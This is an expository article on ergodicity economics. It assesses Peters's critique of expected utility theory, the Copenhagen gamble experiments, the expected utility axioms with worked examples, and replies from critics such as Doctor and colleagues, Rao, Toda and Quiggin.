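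Participants in the experiments could not lose their own money. Under additive dynamics, a participant's wealth in the game could fall to zero or below, but the payout could not be negative. Someone with very little wealth in the game therefore had little to lose from a risky choice. This could lower the measured η in the additive session. It would have less effect in the multiplicative session, where wealth always stays positive. Skjold and colleagues left out choices that could have made wealth negative, which removes the clearest cases. But participants might also have taken more risk earlier because they knew their losses were limited.

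Skjold and colleagues recognise that the lack of real losses, the short period and the controls on wealth could make people depart from the exact growth prediction, so they also tested a weaker version, in which η only has to be higher under multiplicative dynamics. The data support this version most firmly. The close match to the predicted values of 0 and 1 is more impressive, but depends more on the range of payouts, the choice of images and the assumption that people consider one round at a time.

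Peters is an author of the 2026 study, but he had no part in designing or running the first experiment and, as he writes in *The Copenhagen experiment*, did not know about it at the time. Skjold and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by registering their plans and publishing their data and code. This makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but it does not help if the design itself favours one theory. A team with no stake in ergodicity economics could test the theory further with other dynamics. For example, in a game that adds fixed amounts to the square root of wealth, a growth maximiser should have an η of one half.

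## Does expected utility theory assume ergodicity?

The Copenhagen experiments compared growth maximisation with one model of expected utility, but Peters criticises the whole theory. In his 2019 article, he argues that maximising expected wealth is a poor guide when gains and losses compound, that expected utility theory rests on a mistake about ergodicity, and that the dynamics of wealth explain people's choices better than their preferences do. Economists already accept his point about expected wealth. The theory does not rest on a mistake about ergodicity, because its expected value follows from rules of consistent choice that make no assumption about long-run averages. Experiments with gambles give some support to his claim about behaviour, but there is little evidence for it in other settings.

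### Peters's case

Peters begins with the letters between Pascal and Fermat, who were working out what was fair to gamblers, not how they should bet. Within a few years, other writers had made expected value a rule of behaviour, in which people choose the gamble with the highest expected gain. Nobody asked whether the expected value describes what happens to one person over time, and the concept of ergodicity would not appear for another 200 years.

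Nicolas Bernoulli's lottery showed that people do not follow the rule of maximizing expected wealth. Daniel Bernoulli then kept the expected value but calculated it for the usefulness, or utility, of money instead of money itself. Peters thinks this was the wrong fix. In his view, the rule failed because expected wealth does not describe one person's future, but Bernoulli attributed the failure to psychology. Later economists could choose a utility function to fit almost any behaviour, and when their models still failed, many concluded that people were irrational.

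Peters also objects to averaging utility. He argues that the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity physically corresponds to many people pooling their results, which a person deciding alone cannot do.

Peters makes a similar complaint about time. Economists usually account for it separately, by discounting, which they often explain by impatience. Peters thinks growth rates can account for it instead. Someone choosing between a job that pays $12,000 a year and one that pays $2,000 a month takes the monthly pay because it adds money faster, although $12,000 is the larger payment. With savings accounts that pay 4% a year or 1% a month, the same person compares exponential growth rates.

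If Peters is right, some apparent differences in temperament come from circumstances. A person who maximises growth looks bold when wealth changes additively and cautious when it compounds. A rich growth maximiser also looks bolder than a poor one, because the same sum is a smaller share of their wealth.

### Expected wealth as a guide

Economists have known since Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper that expected wealth can be a poor guide to which gambles to take. Farmer points out that a person with logarithmic utility turns down the repeated coin gamble, and that Kelly worked out how to bet on it in 1956.

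Toda traces growth-optimal investment in economics to a 1959 article by Henry Latané, ten years before Merton and Samuelson used expected utility to study investment over time. Doctor and colleagues add that finance researchers routinely use logarithmic returns and treat volatility as central.

Some of the public argument came from confusing expected wealth with expected utility. The statistics blog post *In this particular battle between physicists and economists, I'm taking the economists' side* (2020) quotes a news report that said the coin bet has a positive expected utility, so accepting it might seem a "no-brainer". The bet's expected change in wealth is positive, but its expected change in logarithmic utility is negative. Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, suggests that people who decline such bets may be showing some wisdom. Most economists would agree on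 the basis of existing theory.

### Where the expectation comes from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not start from averages. They considered a person who compares gambles, each of which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and asked what follows if the comparisons are consistent. Modern textbooks usually state four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
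- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if C is better than B and B is better than A, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

The independence axiom is the main reason expected utility theory ranks gambles by an expectation. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities. The reasoning is that if C happens, it makes no difference whether the alternative was A or B, and if C does not happen, the person would rather have A.

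An example shows how these conditions lead to the expected value. Suppose a gamble can leave a person with $60, $100 or $150. By continuity, some chance of $150, with $60 otherwise, is exactly as good to this person as a certain $100. Suppose that chance is 60%. We can then give $60 a utility of 0, $150 a utility of 1 and $100 a utility of 0.6.

Now compare two gambles:

| | $150 | $100 | $60 | Expected money | Expected utility |
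|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier gamble | 30% | 50% | 20% | $107 | 0.60 |
| Riskier gamble | 50% | 10% | 40% | $109 | 0.56 |

By independence, the person can replace the $100 in each gamble with the 60% chance of $150 without making the gamble better or worse. The steadier gamble then offers $150 with probability

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60,

and $60 otherwise. The riskier one offers $150 with probability

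0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56.

The person prefers the higher chance of $150 and so takes the steadier gamble, although its expected money is lower. The two sums are the gambles' expected utilities. Each combines probabilities within a single gamble, and the argument would be the same if the person gambled only once.

The person's answer of 60% reflects their preferences. Someone with linear utility would have answered 44%, and someone with logarithmic utility 56%. The theorem is consistent with all three answers, so it does not determine how cautious a person should be, and Peters is right that it leaves the utility function open.

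### Parallel worlds and long runs

A critic can reject the theorem by rejecting one of its conditions, but Peters's objection that an expected value needs parallel copies or a long run contradicts none of them. Doctor and colleagues note that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who gave other well-known justifications of expected utility, did not rely on averages over people or time either.

They think Peters wrongly supposes that somebody must actually receive the expected utility. In the example, the riskier gamble's 0.56 is a score for ranking it, and no outcome has that utility. To calculate it, the person has to imagine results that may never happen, but does not need to believe that they happen in a parallel world. People imagine such results whenever they plan for something uncertain, as a driver does when buying a spare tyre in case one bursts.

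Expected utility theory does not need ergodicity because it makes no claim about growth. Peters's own method does need it, as Doctor and colleagues also point out, because it treats an expected change as a long-run growth rate.

The theorem doesn't mention time, but its outcomes can be whole histories. If a player must toss the 1.5/0.6 coin 100 times, the theory treats all 100 tosses as one gamble with 101 possible final amounts. A person who judged the sequence by the expected utility of one toss could make a mistake, but the mistake would be in how they described the choice, not in the theory.

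Rao claims that someone maximizing expected utility would reject an endless sequence of these tosses even if their utility were linear. This holds only if we take the limit of wealth before its expectation. Wealth after endless play is zero with probability one, so its expected value is zero. But a person with linear utility would accept any finite number of tosses.

Peters's history is more convincing than his criticism of the modern theory. Bernoulli took the practice of averaging from earlier writers and did not derive it from anything like the independence condition. For about two centuries, economists averaged utilities without a theorem that justified the practice from such a condition. They have had one since 1944, so whether the modern theory is sound no longer depends on why Pascal's successors used expected values.

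### A certain loss and a near-certain gain

Doctor and colleagues also argue that growth is a poor standard for some compounding gambles. They imagine a person with $10,000 choosing between two processes, each lasting three rounds. One divides wealth by 1,000 each round. The other multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 99.99% and divides it by 10^200,000 with probability 0.01%.

| | Certain loss | Near-certain gain |
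|---|---|---|
| Wealth after three rounds | A thousandth of a cent | $10 million with probability 99.97%, otherwise practically nothing |
| Expected change in log₁₀ wealth per round | −3 | −19 |

Virtually everyone would choose the near-certain gain. But its expected change in log wealth per round is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) = −19.0001,

so a growth maximiser must choose the certain loss.

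The calculation comes out this way because one bad round cancels 200,000 good ones. In 10,000 rounds, a player can expect about one bad round. The good rounds raise wealth by about 10,000 powers of ten and the bad one lowers it by 200,000, while the certain loss would lower it by only 30,000. In three rounds, however, the player will almost certainly have no bad rounds. The certain loss becomes more likely than not to be ahead only after about 6,900 rounds, when it would have left the player with less than 10^−20,000 dollars.

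The example depends on treating these extremely small amounts as different from one another. The growth criterion would favour the near-certain gain if the rare loss left more than about 10^−39,999 of the player's wealth. If nobody could fall below one cent, the near-certain gain would never leave a player with less than the certain loss would. Doctor and colleagues have found a weakness of the logarithm near zero, much as Menger found one for very large prizes.

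Many of the utility functions that economists use have the same weakness. A person with logarithmic utility, or with isoelastic utility and η above 1, would also choose the certain loss, while a person with η = 0.5 would choose the near-certain gain. The example does not refute expected utility theory, because an economist can replace a utility function that implies the wrong choice. Someone who holds that people should always maximise growth under multiplicative dynamics cannot change the criterion in this way.

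### Peters's reply

Peters responded in *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), also in *Nature Physics*. His earlier work already contained a possible defence. In 2009 he had warned that a growth rate is a reliable guide only over a long enough period, and his formula for that period gives about 15,600 rounds for the difference between these two processes. By that standard, three rounds are far too few for the growth rates to matter.

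In the 2019 article, Peters also calls growth maximisation a null model, meaning a simple starting point with known shortcomings. He argues that it is better than the usual null model in economics, discounted expected utility, because it removes a conceptual flaw.

Both points make the example less damaging, but they also weaken Peters's claim to have a replacement for expected utility theory. A rule that applies only after thousands of rounds does not help a person choose when they face three. Expected utility theory applies in the same way to three rounds and to 15,000, provided the person can say how much they value the possible results.

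### Why maximise growth?

Peters says that his approach avoids subjective psychology. Rao replies that it makes a psychological assumption, that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. This may be true of professional gamblers, but it isn't true of people who play poker with friends for the company. Rao would accept that if people maximise a growth rate, they should choose as Peters describes.

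A comment quoted in *Meetup Notes*, which records a discussion of Peters's work, makes the same objection to his solution of the St Petersburg paradox. It suggests that he may be begging the question by taking the expected growth rate as the goal. Ford and Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification".

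Rao illustrates the problem with a bet on a cricket match between India and England. The teams are evenly matched, and a friend offers to add 50% to Rao's wealth if India wins and take 40% if England wins. Peters objects to imagining many parallel versions of the match. But to find a time average, Rao would have to imagine the same match repeating again and again, with only the money carried over from one to the next. He finds this stranger than imagining the two ways one match could end.

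Peters and Gell-Mann have a partial answer. Changes in log wealth add up even when a person's gambles are all different, so a growth maximiser does not need to imagine repeating the same match. But this answer assumes that the person wants long-run growth, and Samuelson's objection to Kelly's rule was that some people reasonably want something else.

People also want to spend money during their lives. Doctor and colleagues mention parents, who spend more while raising children, and people who want to avoid a temporary collapse in their income. A rule that only maximises the growth of wealth gives no reason to spend anything before the end. Economists have long used dynamic models for such problems, including models of lifetime saving and Michael Grossman's model of investment in health.

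### Is it pseudoscience?

Toda went further than other critics in June 2023 and called ergodicity economics pseudoscience, arguing mainly that it had produced few testable predictions and was therefore not falsifiable. He kept the charge in a 2024 revision. He was applying the philosopher Karl Popper's standard that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations.

Toda's main example is the choice between a risky asset and a safe one. Using the earlier symbols, where m is the excess drift and σ the volatility, a growth maximiser puts a share m/σ² of their wealth into the risky asset. An investor with isoelastic utility puts in m/(ησ²). For an asset with an excess drift of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the predictions are:

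| Theory | Share in the risky asset |
|---|---|
| Growth maximisation | 100% |
| Expected utility, η = 1 | 100% |
| Expected utility, η = 2 | 50% |
| Expected utility, η = 4 | 25% |

This example counts against Toda's criticism. Given m and σ, growth maximisation predicts the same share for every investor, while expected utility theory allows a different share for each value of η, which researchers cannot observe directly. If two investors agree about m and σ but hold different shares, at least one is not maximising growth. Toda accepts that researchers could test the growth prediction with data on m, σ and investors' holdings. He describes expected utility as testable because the share should change in proportion to m/σ², but growth maximisation predicts that too.

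The programme has also made numerical predictions about experiments, including the values of η that the Copenhagen studies tested, so it is falsifiable. In 2019, Peters wrote that if people did not change their behaviour, one would conclude that the dynamics were unimportant, at least in that experiment.

Toda's other example is more damaging. An investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income, and must decide in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Toda says any first-year doctoral student in economics could write this problem down, and a competent one could solve it on a computer and compare the answer with data. He asks what growth maximisation predicts for this investor.

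Suppose the investor starts with $90,000, has no other income, and gets logarithmic utility from spending in each period, with all three periods counting equally. The best plan is to spend $30,000 in youth, half of the remaining wealth in middle age and the rest in retirement, using the Kelly fraction to invest between periods. Growth maximisation leads to the same investment choice, but it does not determine the $30,000. To get that figure, its supporters would have to add a theory of how people value spending, which is what a utility function provides.

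Toda also lists signs of pseudoscience from Wikipedia, including exaggerated claims, harsh language and a lack of progress. Of the 34 research papers he counted on Peters's website, 22 had been published, only three of them in journals even remotely related to economics. He sees little in the work that goes beyond Kelly. These complaints may be reasons for caution, but they do not show that the predictions cannot fail. The programme's theory of choice is narrow and would become unfalsifiable only if its supporters explained every failed prediction by saying people had different beliefs about the dynamics.

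### A violation that both theories share

Expected utility theory is falsifiable too, and as a description of behaviour it has failed many tests. The best known comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

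This pattern violates independence. The options in the first pair share an 89% chance of $1 million, and those in the second pair share an 89% chance of nothing. Without these shared parts, the two choices are identical. Doctor and colleagues mention Allais to show that another violation of expected utility would not overturn economics, because many economists already use alternatives such as prospect theory, which draws on psychology.

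Growth maximisation, which Peters wants to replace expected utility theory with, cannot explain the pattern either. A growth maximiser calculates the expected change in some function of wealth, so the shared 89% chance also cancels, whatever the function is.

The economist Quiggin, in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, sees Peters's idea as one of many independent rediscoveries of rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982. In this theory, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank from worst to best. A rare extreme outcome can therefore get more weight than its probability, which allows the Allais pattern. Quiggin links the two ideas because a person who keeps taking small chances of disaster will very probably suffer one eventually. He adds that he had not followed all the details of Peters's argument.

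Peters's theory and rank-dependent utility are less alike than Quiggin suggests. Peters transforms wealth and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while rank-dependent utility changes the weights. The two become similar over long sequences of compounding gambles, because the option with the fastest long-run growth eventually has the highest median. Ranking options by their medians is an extreme rank-dependent rule that puts all the weight on the middle outcome.

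### A defence from outside the programme

Phenomenal World's *Decision Making in a Dynamic World* (2020), the most persuasive outside defence of Peters, agrees with critics that he overstates his case in claiming that economists made a mathematical error. It interprets him as proposing a theory that suits real decisions better. People live through time, and a theory that starts from growth can explain their caution about the coin or the St Petersburg lottery without first assuming how they feel about risk. The essay also cites experiments in which people who violated expected utility theory earned more money than those who followed it, and concludes that expected utility theory is not a desirable standard.

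The simplicity argument is good when stakes compound and the person cares mainly about wealth in the distant future, because growth maximisation then makes a definite prediction and needs no measurement of η. Higher earnings are weaker evidence against expected utility theory, which does not require people to maximise earnings. A cautious person may knowingly give up some money for a safer result.

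The essay questions whether people maximise anything, including growth, and presents the priority heuristic as a better alternative. The psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed this rule in 2006. A person first compares the worst outcomes of two gambles. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, the person takes the gamble with the better minimum. Otherwise, the person compares the probabilities of the worst outcomes and then, if necessary, the sizes of the best outcomes.

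Someone who applied this rule to final wealth would also refuse the coin toss. The minimum is $100 if they keep their money and $60 if they toss, and the $40 difference is more than a tenth of the $150 maximum. But they would also refuse if later tosses added and subtracted fixed sums, or if heads had a 99% chance. The rule therefore does not predict the change in behaviour between additive and multiplicative dynamics that the Copenhagen experiments found. The essay presents Peters and the psychologists as allies because both take bad paths seriously, but their theories predict different behaviour.

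### Do dynamics explain more than preferences?

Peters writes that "perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are." The Copenhagen experiments support part of this, although the shift in caution could have other explanations. Participants also differed in ways that the dynamics did not explain.

Attitudes to risk differ more outside these experiments. Doctor and colleagues cite a study of 2,939 people in 30 countries that found variation in these attitudes, and they say economists have used such variation to explain behaviour like smoking and saving too little. Some of the variation could come from people's circumstances, since income, debts and access to insurance all affect how a loss would change a person's future. Researchers would have to measure those circumstances before they could say how much of the remaining variation is due to preferences.

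Doctor and colleagues argue that time doesn't deserve priority just because it is present in every decision. They point out that molecules are also present in every decision, yet nobody concludes that economists should study molecular dynamics. In a summary of the critique, their institute describes Peters's work as "entirely based on elementary misunderstandings". But in discussing the first Copenhagen experiment, Doctor and colleagues conclude that ergodicity economics and expected utility "should not compete but should collaborate", because both time and uncertainty matter there.

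Many economic choices involve no growth process. Rao asks how Peters's theory would divide a shopping budget between two goods. Someone who buys left and right shoes wants equal numbers of each. An economist can express this preference in a utility function but cannot infer it from the dynamics of the shopper's wealth.

Rao suggests fisheries as a better place to test the theory. Fish populations grow roughly exponentially when they are small and more slowly as they approach the limit of their habitat, and researchers have good data on stocks and catches. Economists usually assume that fishers maximise profit. Rao proposes deriving an objective from how the stock grows and checking whether it predicts catches better. The test would need care because Peters's theory concerns the growth of a fisher's own wealth, which does not include fish in the open sea until the fisher catches them. A fishery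 with a single owner would suit the test better, because an owner who takes too many fish this year has a smaller stock to grow next year.
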